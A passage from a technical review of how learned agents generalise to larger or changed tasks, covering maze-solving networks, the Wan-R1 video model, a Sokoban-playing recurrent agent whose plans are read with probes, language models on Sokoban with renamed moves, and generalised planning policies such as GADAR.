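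In this report's terms, the 99×99 mazes test size-based generalisation. The mazes with loops have the same rules but can't be solved by filling dead ends, so they are a structural test for a network that relies on that method. They would not be structurally new for a network that had learned to search outward from the start. Training did not favour outward search, because both methods give the same answer on a loop-free maze. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions. The agent that ran to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere is another example.

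### Training on mazes with loops

One remedy is to put loops in the training set. Knutson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 9×9 mazes with different values of $p$, using DT-Net's design and a simpler relative of PI-Net called IT-Net. Raising $p$ from 0 to just 0.01 greatly increased accuracy across all the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. By the formula above, about 15% of 9×9 mazes have a loop when $p = 0.01$.

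As $p$ rose further, overall accuracy kept improving, but the networks became worse at generalising to larger mazes. The DT-Net trained without loops still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. The networks trained with loops performed worse the further the test mazes were from their training conditions, and Knutson and colleagues could not match these networks' answers to any known algorithm. They tested the networks on changes in maze size and loops, but not on open starting points.

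Part of the decline on larger mazes may come from extra loops, because at a fixed $p$ larger mazes have more of them. At $p = 0.01$, a 9×9 maze has 0.16 loops on average, while a 59×59 maze, with 841 removable walls, has about eight. A cleaner test would fix the number of loops, or their density along the route, and change only the size.

Explicitly teaching networks the steps of a search method does not seem to solve the problem either. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* reports that recurrent networks trained to imitate systematic search strategies in mazes reproduced those strategies at test time, but generalised less well than networks trained only on the final answer. The imitating networks' performance collapsed on mazes with a different topology (pattern of connections).

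### Wan-R1: reinforcement learning on easy mazes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained a video-generating model on mazes with reinforcement learning. The model receives a picture of a maze and a written instruction, and generates a video of an object, such as a ball, moving from the start to the goal. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from videos of solved mazes. When they skipped this stage, the final model never produced an exactly correct path.

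In the second stage, the model generates eight videos for each maze. A program tracks the moving object and compares its path with the known shortest path. Half of the reward depends on how much of the shortest path the object follows before its first mistake. Another 30% is for following it exactly, and 20% is for keeping the maze unchanged on screen, since a model could otherwise "solve" a maze by erasing a wall. Training then raises the probability of the videos that scored above the average for their group of eight.

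The mazes come from VR-Bench (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning via Video*), which has five types of puzzle. Regular mazes have a square grid, irregular mazes have curved paths, 3D mazes have several levels, trapfields have traps to avoid instead of walls, and the fifth type is Sokoban. To test the effect of difficulty, Liu and colleagues trained only on easy puzzles and tested on easy, medium and hard ones. Each cell in the table below shows the percentage of exactly correct paths after the first stage alone, then after reinforcement learning.

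| Puzzle type | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.0 / 87.5 | 4.2 / 66.7 | 0.0 / 29.2 |
| Irregular | 83.3 / 79.2 | 66.7 / 45.8 | 54.2 / 20.8 |
| 3D | 41.7 / 87.5 | 0.0 / 95.8 | 4.2 / 91.7 |
| Trapfield | 62.5 / 79.2 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 12.5 / 75.9 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 / 75.0 | 0.0 / 12.5 | 0.0 / 4.2 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved results on hard 3D mazes and trapfields but worsened them on irregular mazes at every difficulty level. Liu and colleagues write that Wan-R1 reached 68.4% on hard irregular mazes by a more lenient measure, the share of the path completed before the first mistake. However, their table lists that score for the model without reinforcement learning and 51.6% for Wan-R1.

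A model can improve on hard puzzles without generalising better. On regular mazes, the first-stage model got none of the easy puzzles exactly right, so much of the later improvement came from learning the easy level properly. Wan-R1's score still fell by 58 percentage points from easy to hard puzzles. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each is based on about 24 puzzles, so small differences are unreliable.

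These tests also vary more than size. Wan and colleagues make the puzzles harder by enlarging the maze, for example from 5×5 to 7×7, changing the number of branches and adding obstacles. On trapfields, Wan-R1 did better on medium puzzles than on easy ones, so the labels do not reliably rank the puzzles by difficulty for this model.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on each maze type and tested it on the others. The model trained on 3D mazes traced 94.4% of new 3D mazes exactly, but only 6.9% of irregular mazes and no regular mazes or Sokoban puzzles. The model trained on trapfields traced no regular, irregular or 3D mazes exactly. Scores on the other types were about as low without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues report a gain of up to 51.4 points on "out-of-distribution maze types", but this matches the rise from 38.9% to 90.3% on trapfields for a model trained on trapfields.

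The results look much better when measured by success rate, which checks only whether the object ends up at the goal. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on Sokoban reached the goal in 48.6% of regular mazes, up from 0.5%. But Wan and colleagues saw many videos in which the ball went through walls. In their experiments, a model trained on trapfields without reinforcement learning reached the goal in 93.1% of regular mazes but followed the correct path in none.

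Even the low exact scores may not show a failure to handle new rules, because the maze types also look different. Liu and colleagues tested Wan-R1 on trapfields with new textures and unchanged rules, and its exact score fell from 90.3% to zero. They report identical scores for two new textures on every maze type, so one set may have been copied by mistake. If the drop is real, changing the appearance alone was enough to make the model fail, and a test of new maze rules would have to keep the textures and drawing style the same.

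## Sokoban: larger levels and changed layouts

Researchers have also tested generalisation to larger levels in Sokoban. Unlike the recurrent maze networks, the agent learned by reinforcement learning and has to act one move at a time. It can't undo a bad push, whereas a maze network can revise its route until the last iteration.

### Boxoban and the DRC agent

Most of this work uses Boxoban, a large collection of computer-generated Sokoban levels. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built it for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, which tested whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan without a built-in model of the game. Every level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, leaving an 8×8 area to play in. The agent gains points for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing the level, and loses a small amount for each move.

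The main Boxoban training set has 900,000 levels. Guez and colleagues also filtered levels to make harder sets with the same grid size and number of boxes. A level counts as medium if one trained agent failed it ten times in a row, and as hard if a stronger agent did too.

The agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three recurrent layers. It runs them three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. Like the maze networks, it applies the same small filters at every square. Its internal state has the shape of the grid, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer.

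In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own 1.29-million-parameter copy of the DRC for two billion moves. It solved 99.3% of new ordinary levels and 76.6% of new medium ones. These are fresh instances, as in CoinRun, and the DRC performs well on them even after training on far fewer levels. When Guez and colleagues gave it only 10,000 training levels, the gap between its performance on training and test levels was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move.

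### Reading the plan

A probe is a very simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the network probably represents the fact in a fairly direct form. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction used only the numbers stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the picture of the board instead, so the network must have computed the answer itself. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

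The probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on their copy predicted about 90% of box pushes 50 moves ahead. They also edited the internal numbers to make the probe predict a different direction, and in 49% of cases the agent then pushed the box that way. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Many of the failed edits would have got the box stuck. The stored paths therefore at least partly determine the agent's moves, and it is reasonable to call them a plan.

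The agent takes time to form its plan. A thinking step is a turn on which the experimenter shows the agent the board but doesn't carry out its move. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and over those steps the plan became longer and predicted the agent's later moves better. Without this extra time, the agent failed some levels that it otherwise solved. On those levels, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early, before it had a workable plan for the other boxes.

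Early in a level, the agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each move lowers its score. Giving it six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these circles, which suggests that most of them delay a push until the plan is ready. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result in similar agents. An agent with two layers started with a less complete plan than one with four, but it caught up over the next few moves and scored almost the same.

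### A new output layer for larger grids

The DRC cannot play a 20×20 level. Its filters would work on a grid of any size, but its output layer, which turns the internal state into a move, has a separate weight for every number at every square. On a 10×10 grid, this layer connects 3,200 numbers to 256 units using 819,200 weights, nearly two thirds of the network's total. A 20×20 grid produces 12,800 numbers, and the layer has no weights for the extra ones.

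Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output layer with probes that predict the agent's next move from each square separately, and a small formula that combines these predictions over the whole grid. They fitted the replacement's 135 parameters on 10×10 levels only, so neither it nor the rest of the network was trained on larger ones.

The replacement only roughly copies the original layer, choosing the same move 77.9% of the time on medium levels. If every mismatch caused failure, the agent would finish a 30-move level less than once in a thousand attempts. It does far better, presumably because most mismatches only waste a move or do things in a different order.

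With the new output, the agent solved levels such as a 13×17 puzzle from XSokoban, a collection made for human players. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on 23 such collections from a Sokoban website. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within 10×10 squares, 38 of the 203 that were more than ten squares long in only one direction, and 64 of the 484 that were longer than ten in both. The table shows results without thinking steps for some of the collections.

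| Collection | Levels | Solved | Levels larger than 10×10 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 0 | – |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 19 | 73.7% |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 51 | 47.1% |
| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 54 | 48.1% | 40 | 45.0% |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 17 | 5.9% |
| Howard's 2nd set | 40 | 12.5% | 22 | 0% |
| Howard's 1st set | 100 | 4.0% | 54 | 0% |
| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 39 | 2.6% |
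| Sokoban | 50 | 0% | 48 | 0% |

Across all collections, success falls from 45% to 13% as levels grow, but much of this drop comes from which collections contain the large levels. The agent solved 56 of 110 large levels in the two Sokoban Jr. collections and Simple Sokoban, but only about 3 of 370 in the other 20 collections combined. It did best on Dimitri & Yorick, a collection made for children that has no large levels.

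Within each of these two collections, the agent solved a smaller share of the larger levels. In Simple Sokoban it solved all ten of the smaller levels but only 24 of the 51 larger ones. The difference was much smaller in Sokoban Jr. 2, where it solved 8 of 14 smaller levels and 18 of 40 larger ones. The larger levels may also have more boxes or trickier layouts, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size.

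The score of 45% on levels within 10×10 is also well below the original agent's score on Boxoban, so part of the loss must come from something other than size, either the rough output layer or the unfamiliar style of levels designed by people. Running the modified agent on ordinary Boxoban levels would separate the two causes. Some failures have to do with neither size nor the output layer. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues show one level in which the agent tries forever to put two boxes on the same target.

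### Why long corridors fail

To test the effect of size more directly, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level that they could enlarge without adding difficult choices. The agent must push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a zig-zag of vertical lanes, and a larger grid has more and longer lanes. The agent solved every version up to 15×15, which has five lanes, and failed on every larger one. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the rest of the path, however many thinking steps it had. The maze networks, by contrast, could often solve larger mazes if they ran for longer.

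A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the planning mechanism from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. For each direction, the network has several channels. Each channel holds one number per square, which is high where the network plans to push a box in that direction. Filters extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turn it when the way ahead is blocked. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so that another route can replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

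The network repeats this local rule across the grid, as DT-Net does when it fills dead ends, and the rule does not depend on the grid's size. However, the signal fades as the path gets longer. On a 40×40 level, the original network could not extend a plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. It had trained on 8×8 playing areas, so its weights had only needed to carry a plan a short way.

As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose each extension multiplies the signal by 0.8. After 8 squares, 17% of the signal is left, which may be enough to act on, but after 25 squares only 0.4% is left. Making the filters 1.2 times stronger raises the multiplier to 0.96, which leaves 36% after 25 squares.

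Taufeeque and colleagues did essentially this by multiplying the weights that update the internal state by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of another level that it had previously solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30. (The main text gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) Larger factors made the network brittle because it could no longer abandon wrong paths. In the simplified calculation, a factor of 1.4 would multiply the signal by 1.12 at each square, so it would grow instead of fading.

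The DRC therefore had at least two separate size limits. The design of the output layer ruled out larger grids before training began, so that limit isn't evidence of what the agent learned. The fading signal was a result of training, because levels with short paths didn't require the network to learn stronger weights. Most of the planning method already worked on 20×20 levels, but testing only whether the agent could play them would not have shown this.

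The new output layer was fitted without larger levels, so the results with it are a fair zero-shot test of the network's core. But the researchers chose the factor of 1.2 after studying failures on large levels, so the 25×25 result is good evidence for their explanation but weaker evidence that the agent generalises.

Other designs avoid the first limit. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes an agent that treats the level as a graph, so its network accepts any number of squares. After training on 10×10 levels with four boxes, it solved 96.7% of 8×8 levels with three boxes and 89% of 15×15 levels with five, without any changes to the network's structure. The DRC did better at the size both had trained on. The 89% can't be compared directly with the DRC's results on the website's collections, which contain much harder levels.

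### More boxes on the same grid

A level can also be made larger by adding boxes. Guez and colleagues tested the DRC on levels with up to seven boxes on the same 10×10 grid. With seven boxes, its success rate dropped by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller version of the DRC and 34% for an earlier agent.

*Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (Pastukhov, 2025) presents HalfWeg, an agent with a hierarchy of six policies. The top policy proposes a position halfway to the solution, the next splits each half again, and the lowest outputs four moves at a time, so a plan can have up to 128 moves. Pastukhov trained HalfWeg on Boxoban's four-box levels, then tested it on 10×10 levels from a different generator.

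| Boxes | Solved | Average length of the generator's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 12.3 |
| 2 | 76.8% | 22.0 |
| 3 | 73.3% | 22.7 |
| 4 | 76.7% | 21.9 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 20.4 |
| 7 | 82.1% | 18.0 |
| 9 | 79.4% | 17.2 |

The agent did slightly better with nine boxes than with four, but this may overstate how well it generalises to more boxes, because the generator's solutions get shorter as boxes are added. With four boxes they take about 5.5 moves per box, and with nine boxes fewer than two, so many of the boxes must start right next to a target. The four-box levels were also easier than the training levels. HalfWeg solved 76.7% of them but only 46% of Boxoban's test levels under the same procedure, which allowed it one plan for each possible final position of the player.

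The result shows that extra boxes don't disrupt the agent, even though a network could easily have learned to rely on there being exactly four, but it doesn't establish that the agent can plan for nine boxes that get in each other's way. A better test would hold the solution length per box constant, or at least report results for levels of similar length.

Training on levels with many boxes does not guarantee success on new levels either. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) trained agents on 9×9 levels, which had one to ten boxes in the randomly generated sets. On some test levels, agents from every training method failed, although they were also handicapped by seeing only a 5×5 area in front of them.

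### Language models and renamed actions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., 2025) tested two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on larger levels and also ran a quite different kind of test. The models trained on 6×6 levels with one box. Each prompt contained the rules and the board as text, and the model had to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right".

Most of the training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The simplest version used only a solver's moves as examples. Other versions added written reasoning to the examples, or gave the four moves new random names in each prompt. Lin and colleagues also trained one version of each model with reinforcement learning, after a short supervised start because the untrained models hardly ever earned a reward.

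The size tests used a 10×10 grid, a second box, or both. In the renaming tests, the level stayed at 6×6 with one box, but the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. The table shows the percentage of levels that Qwen solved. The renaming column gives the range over three sets of names (numbers, letters and arbitrary symbols).

| Training | Same as training | Renamed moves | 10×10, one box | 6×6, two boxes | 10×10, two boxes |
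|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Moves only, varied names | 91 | 84–92 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| With reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| With reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97–100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55–76 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

The model trained on moves alone solved none of the levels with renamed moves. It had not just memorised its training levels, since it solved 64% of levels on a larger grid. Lin and colleagues found the cause by keeping the prompt that asked for numbers but making the game accept only the old words. The model then solved 93% of the levels. It had been playing well but ignoring the new names, because the part of the prompt that names the moves had never changed in training.

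Varying the names during training fixed this almost completely, but it made the model slightly worse on every size test. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised the score on levels with two boxes from 35% to 57%. The two kinds of test therefore measure different abilities, and a change that improves results on one may not improve results on the other.

Renaming the moves changes the interface, which is how the agent receives information and sends its choices. The board is no larger and pushes work as before, so any solution to the original level also solves the renamed one once the move names are translated. The prompt states the new names, so the model has all the information it needs. The new textures in the maze tests of Wan-R1 also changed the interface, in that case by altering what the model sees. Failing either test shows a weakness, but it is not evidence about how the model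 handles larger levels or new rules.

These results are more informative about test design than about reinforcement learning. There was only one such version of each model, and the Llama version solved just 43% of levels of the kind it had trained on. As described, the reward was for matching the solver's move, which is close to imitation. Lin and colleagues also selected the training checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, so all of the scores are probably somewhat too high. Every grid size had the same limit of 30 moves, which left less room for detours on larger grids.

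### The rules stayed the same throughout

These tests used larger grids, longer corridors, more boxes, unfamiliar level designs or new names for the moves, but they all kept Sokoban's rules and goal the same.

The analysis of the DRC's weights shows that its filters extend a path by one square for each push, because a box moved one square per push in every training level. On the ice levels imagined earlier, the network would presumably plan stops on squares where a sliding box cannot stop. Stronger weights would only extend the wrong plan further. The agent would need different filters or some way to work out the new rule while playing, and success on a 40×40 level is no evidence that it has either.

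## Planning domains: one policy for any number of objects

The DRC needed repairs before it could play larger Sokoban levels. Researchers in classical planning look from the start for a single policy that solves every problem of a given kind, whatever its size, and they can sometimes prove that they have found one.

A classical planning problem consists of a domain and an instance. The domain sets the rules by listing the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can be true (such as "block x is on block y"), and the action types with their conditions and effects. The instance adds the objects, the starting state and the goal. A domain is thus a task family whose rules are written down. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, define generalised planning as finding policies for whole collections of instances that share a domain.

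### Clearing a block

In Blocksworld, a gripper moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. Suppose the goal is to clear block A, so that nothing rests on it. Bonet and Geffner give a policy with two rules that use only two features: $n$, the number of blocks above A, and $H$, which is true when the gripper holds a block.

- Pick up: if $H$ is false and $n > 0$, choose a move that makes $H$ true and lowers $n$.
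- Put down: if $H$ is true, choose a move that makes $H$ false and leaves $n$ the same.

If C is on B and B is on A, the gripper lifts C, which lowers $n$ from 2 to 1. It can put C on the table or on another stack, but not back on B, because that would raise $n$. It then lifts B, and A is clear. The rules don't use the blocks' names or number, and their conditions depend only on whether $n$ is zero, so they work the same way for a tower of 200 blocks.

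To solve every instance, a policy must never get stuck, never enter a state from which the goal is unreachable, and never run forever. The last condition is usually the hardest to check, but here the proof is short. Neither rule raises $n$, and $n$ can't go below zero, so $n$ changes only a finite number of times. Every pick-up lowers $n$, so the pick-up rule can't apply after the last change. The put-down rule can then apply at most once before the run ends, because it makes $H$ false and only a pick-up could make $H$ true again.

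The other two conditions depend on facts about Blocksworld. The gripper can always lift the top block of a stack, the table always has room, and every move is reversible. A run can therefore end only when A is clear.

The proof would fail if the put-down rule allowed $n$ to change, because the gripper could then put a block back on the tower and lift it again forever.

### Learning features from small problems

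A program can find these features automatically. The one used by Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* combines a domain's predicates into a large pool of candidate features and lists every state and move in a few small problems. A solver then looks for the simplest set of features that separates good moves from bad ones and goal states from other states.

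One five-block training problem was enough for the task of clearing a block. The solver chose $n$, $H$ and a feature for whether the target is clear from 532 candidate features. Francès and colleagues also trained on five-block problems in which the goal could be any arrangement of the blocks. The resulting policy used three features and solved all 100 test problems, which had 10 to 30 blocks. They proved that this policy is correct for any number of blocks.

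Listing every state is practical only for very small problems. Bonet and Geffner instead take example plans from an existing planner and choose features in a way that guarantees termination. Their method found policies for 20 of 34 domains. The Blocksworld policy, trained on ten-block problems, solved all 30 test problems with 20 to 45 blocks, although in a few states it needed a small search to find the next step. They ran such larger tests in 14 domains, and the policies solved every problem in 13. In the other, a sandwich-making and serving domain called Childsnack, the policy solved 41.7% of the problems.

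In 11 of the 14 domains without a policy, at least one necessary move did not register in any feature in the pool. Bonet and Geffner think a larger pool would not help in most of these domains, because their grammar can't express the features a policy needs.

For Sokoban levels with one box on a 7×7 grid, their method produced a policy with 50 rules and 15 features that solved the eight training levels, but they call it highly overfitted. The policy for clearing a block had only two rules. A large number of rules suggests that the method recorded particular situations because it found no short general policy.

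Such recipes are easier to find in some domains than in others. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on domains where finding some plan is computationally easy, even if finding the shortest is hard. Its planner, MOOSE, solves small problems and works backwards from the goal to find which facts each plan needed. If a robot has to bring a cake to the kitchen and there is a dog in the kitchen, the learned rules don't mention the dog. MOOSE beat existing planners by large margins in these domains, but that doesn't show that an equally compact policy exists for Sokoban.

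### Graph neural networks

Other researchers train a graph neural network, which doesn't need a list of candidate features. The network stores a short list of numbers for each object. For each true fact, it passes messages between the objects in that fact, so "C is on B" updates the numbers for C and B. The network accepts any number of objects because all facts with the same predicate use the same message function and the results are summed over all objects.

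Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, trained one such network for each domain on optimal plans for small problems. They tested the networks on increasingly large problems, stopping when the success rate fell below 30% or the problems reached 100 objects. They also used test problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition to compare the networks with LAMA-first, a classical planner that searches for a plan from scratch each time. Both had one minute per problem.

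| Domain | Objects in training | Largest size tested | Competition problems solved by network | Solved by LAMA-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 55 | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Childsnack | 8–38 | 100 | 54.4% | 35.2% |
| Ferry | 3–25 | 100 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 62 | 37.8% | 16.9% |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 100 | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Satellite | 5–31 | 100 | 66.7% | 85.6% |
| Transport | 6–38 | 100 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
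| Average | – | – | 59.7% | 54.9% |

In five of the seven domains, networks trained on problems with at most 38 objects still solved at least 30% of problems with about 100. The early stop in Blocksworld may be due to the test's move limit, which was 100 plus one per object, or 155 moves for 55 blocks. A block that the gripper has to put aside and later stack takes four moves, so if 40 of the 55 blocks need this, even a perfect policy runs out of moves. On the competition problems, the Blocksworld network's plans averaged 232 moves.

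Müller and colleagues also found a failure that one could easily mistake for an inability to handle larger problems. A simpler version of their network learned only to predict the cost of the moves in the example plans. It fitted these costs well but gave nearly the same cost to every other move, so it chose almost at random. In Blocksworld its success rate fell below 30% at about five blocks, well within the training range. They fixed this by penalising the network whenever it rated another move as highly as the one in the plan.

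Reinforcement learning also works in planning domains. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) used it to train graph networks on small instances, then tested them on larger ones. The paper attributes the remaining failures mostly to what the networks can represent and to the complexity of the domains, not to reinforcement learning.

*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a short search before each decision. The search discards any state that doesn't make some fact true for the first time, and the policy chooses among the remaining states, which may be many moves away. In a delivery domain, picking up and delivering $n$ packages takes $2n$ decisions on a grid of any size, so a larger grid adds no extra chances for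 errors to compound. Together, the policies and search outperformed LAMA on the 2023 competition problems, which include a Blocksworld problem with 488 blocks.

### Why a few abstract states are enough

The policy for clearing A distinguishes only four situations, since $H$ is either true or false and $n$ is either zero or positive. With one block above A, the agent only has to lift it. With two, it must put the first block down before it can lift the second. Taller towers repeat the same situations, so an agent that has learned what to do with two blocks above A doesn't need to learn anything more to clear them.

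Karia and Srivastava (2022), in *Relational Abstractions for Generalized Reinforcement Learning on Symbolic Problems*, apply the same idea to Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. One of their tasks is to keep a network of computers running by rebooting those that fail. They describe each state by counts, such as the number of computers running, so the input has the same length for any number of computers. The agent can then use what it learns on a small network as a starting point on a larger one.

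Mustakim and Lehnert give a general theory of this effect. An abstraction $\phi$ assigns each history of actions and observations to an abstract state, such as one of the eight directions of movement in the game of hot and cold. Let $\pi^\phi$ be the policy that is best according to the abstract model of the training task, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the test task. The theorem limits how much reward the agent loses in the test by using $\pi^\phi$:

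$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^\phi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{d} \left( E_{\text{approx}}(d) + E_{\text{OOD}}(d) \right).$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward in the test, with later rewards counting for less, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how quickly their weight falls. The sum has one term for each of the two policies, and $d$ is how often that policy visits each situation in the test. Errors in rarely visited situations therefore count for little.

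The approximation error, $E_{\text{approx}}$, measures what the agent loses by treating different histories as the same. It is

$$E_{\text{approx}}(d) = \lVert \varepsilon_r \rVert_d + \frac{\gamma}{2} V_{\max} \lVert \varepsilon_p \rVert_d,$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the abstract model's errors in predicting rewards and transitions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward possible. The estimation error, $E_{\text{OOD}}$ (for "out of distribution"), has the same form, but it compares the abstract model of the training task with that of the test task. It is large if the same abstract state leads to different results in the two.

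Using more abstract states reduces the approximation error, but it also makes it more likely that the test will reach states the agent never visited in training. Mustakim and Lehnert estimate this risk by assuming that every pattern of visits to the abstract states is equally likely. With $K$ abstract states and $T$ training steps, the expected share of test time in unvisited states is

$$\frac{K-1}{T+K-1}.$$

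After 1,000 training steps, this figure is 0.7% for 8 abstract states and 91% for 10,000. Enough training can cover all the abstract states if their number is fixed, but if it grows with the task, a larger task always brings states the agent has not seen.

They illustrate the trade-off in hot and cold with agents that remember only their last few moves and signals. Training episodes again started close to the goal, and test episodes started 50 steps away. Agents that remembered one or two steps made many mistakes because they had too little information. A memory of four steps worked best. With longer memories, the agents increasingly met sequences that had never occurred in training, and then moved at random.

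Mustakim and Lehnert built these policies by listing every possible sequence, not by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows that a small abstraction helps, but not that reinforcement learning would find one. They leave finding one with reinforcement learning to future research.

The bound can also be too pessimistic. In the Blocksworld example, one pick-up in two brings $n$ to zero when there are two blocks above A, compared with one in twenty when there are twenty. The abstract models of the two tasks therefore differ, so a bound of this kind would allow for a loss even though the policy makes no mistakes in either task.

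### When the domain changes

The theorem assumes that training and test tasks have the same transitions, rewards and observations, and differ only in where the agent starts, so it does not cover tasks with new rules. One could treat the rule as a hidden part of the starting state, but then the estimation error could be large. For example, if "warm" in the test meant that the agent had moved away from the goal, the agent would still assign every history to one of its eight directions and would walk steadily the wrong way.

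Something similar can happen to the policy for clearing A. Suppose the table has room for only three stacks and no block may rest on a smaller one, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A is the largest block, and the others sit on top of it in order of size. The agent can still compute $n$ and $H$, and the old policy still works with up to three blocks above A. With four, the gripper puts the smallest block in one free space and the second smallest in the other. It then lifts the third, but the only place to put it is back above A, which the put-down rule forbids. The gripper needs to move the smallest block onto the second smallest before lifting the third, but the pick-up rule excludes that move because it doesn't lower $n$. The features no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones, and a test with small towers would not reveal this.

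Even adding an action that does nothing can break a policy. In the Spanner domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners. At empty locations, the policy that Francès and colleagues learned allows any action that leaves two of its counts unchanged. In the original domain, only walking on does this. They point out that the policy would also allow an action that does nothing, so the agent could stand still forever if the domain had one.

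If the new domain has different predicates, a standard graph network can't run at all, because it has no message function for them.

### One policy for several domains

*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) gets around this by giving the network the domain's rules as part of its input. It describes each predicate by which actions require it, which make it true and which make it false, instead of by its name. For example, picking up a ball makes a fact true that dropping the ball requires, and a passenger boarding a lift makes a fact true that getting out requires, so GADAR's descriptions of the two facts have the same structure.

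Mangannavar and colleagues trained GADAR on planner-generated solutions to small problems from seven domains, then tested it on an eighth without further training, holding out each of the eight domains in turn. The test problems were up to ten times larger than the training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The last column shows the results when the tested domain was among the seven used for training.

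| Domain | Random moves | GADAR, domain held out | GADAR, domain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitall | 6.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 |
| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 23.0 | 74.6 |
| Rovers | 5.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 19.0 | 61.9 |
| Grid | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 |
| Logistics | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Average | 3.3 | 22.6 | 58.3 |

GADAR beat random moves in every held-out domain, so some of what it learned transfers to rules it has not trained on. A version that identified predicates by name did about as well as GADAR on the training domains but solved none of the held-out problems. Most of GADAR's success depends on how it receives the rules. Without direct links from each action to the actions it makes possible, or marks for how close an action is to the goal, a version with the full domain description solved only 0.6%.

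The average of 22.6% reflects two difficulties, because the held-out problems were both new in kind and larger than any in training. Mangannavar and colleagues also tested GADAR on small problems from the held-out domains, and it solved 36.2% of them. But random moves solved 28.9%, including nearly all the small problems in Visitall, where the agent only has to visit every square of a grid. The small problems are therefore too easy to show how much of the difficulty comes from the new rules alone.

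The domains also differ in how new they are. Several involve picking things up, carrying them and putting them down, so a held-out domain may have a familiar structure with different names. But similarity doesn't guarantee success. Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, shares this structure with Miconic, the lift domain, but GADAR solved only 6% of Gripper problems when Gripper was held out.

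In Logistics, packages travel by truck within cities and by plane between them. Loading a truck and loading a plane have the same conditions and effects except for the type of vehicle, so GADAR may be unable to distinguish them, even when only one helps. This would also explain why it did no better when Logistics was in its training set, while the version that used names reached 18.6%. GADAR can run in a new domain because it ignores names, but in Logistics this seems to discard information that the policy needs.

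## Meta-World and LatentGym: holding out whole task families

The tests of GADAR held out one whole planning domain at a time. Meta-World does something similar with 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door, pressing a button or inserting a peg. In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers were testing adaptation on very narrow sets of tasks, such as making a simulated robot run at different speeds.

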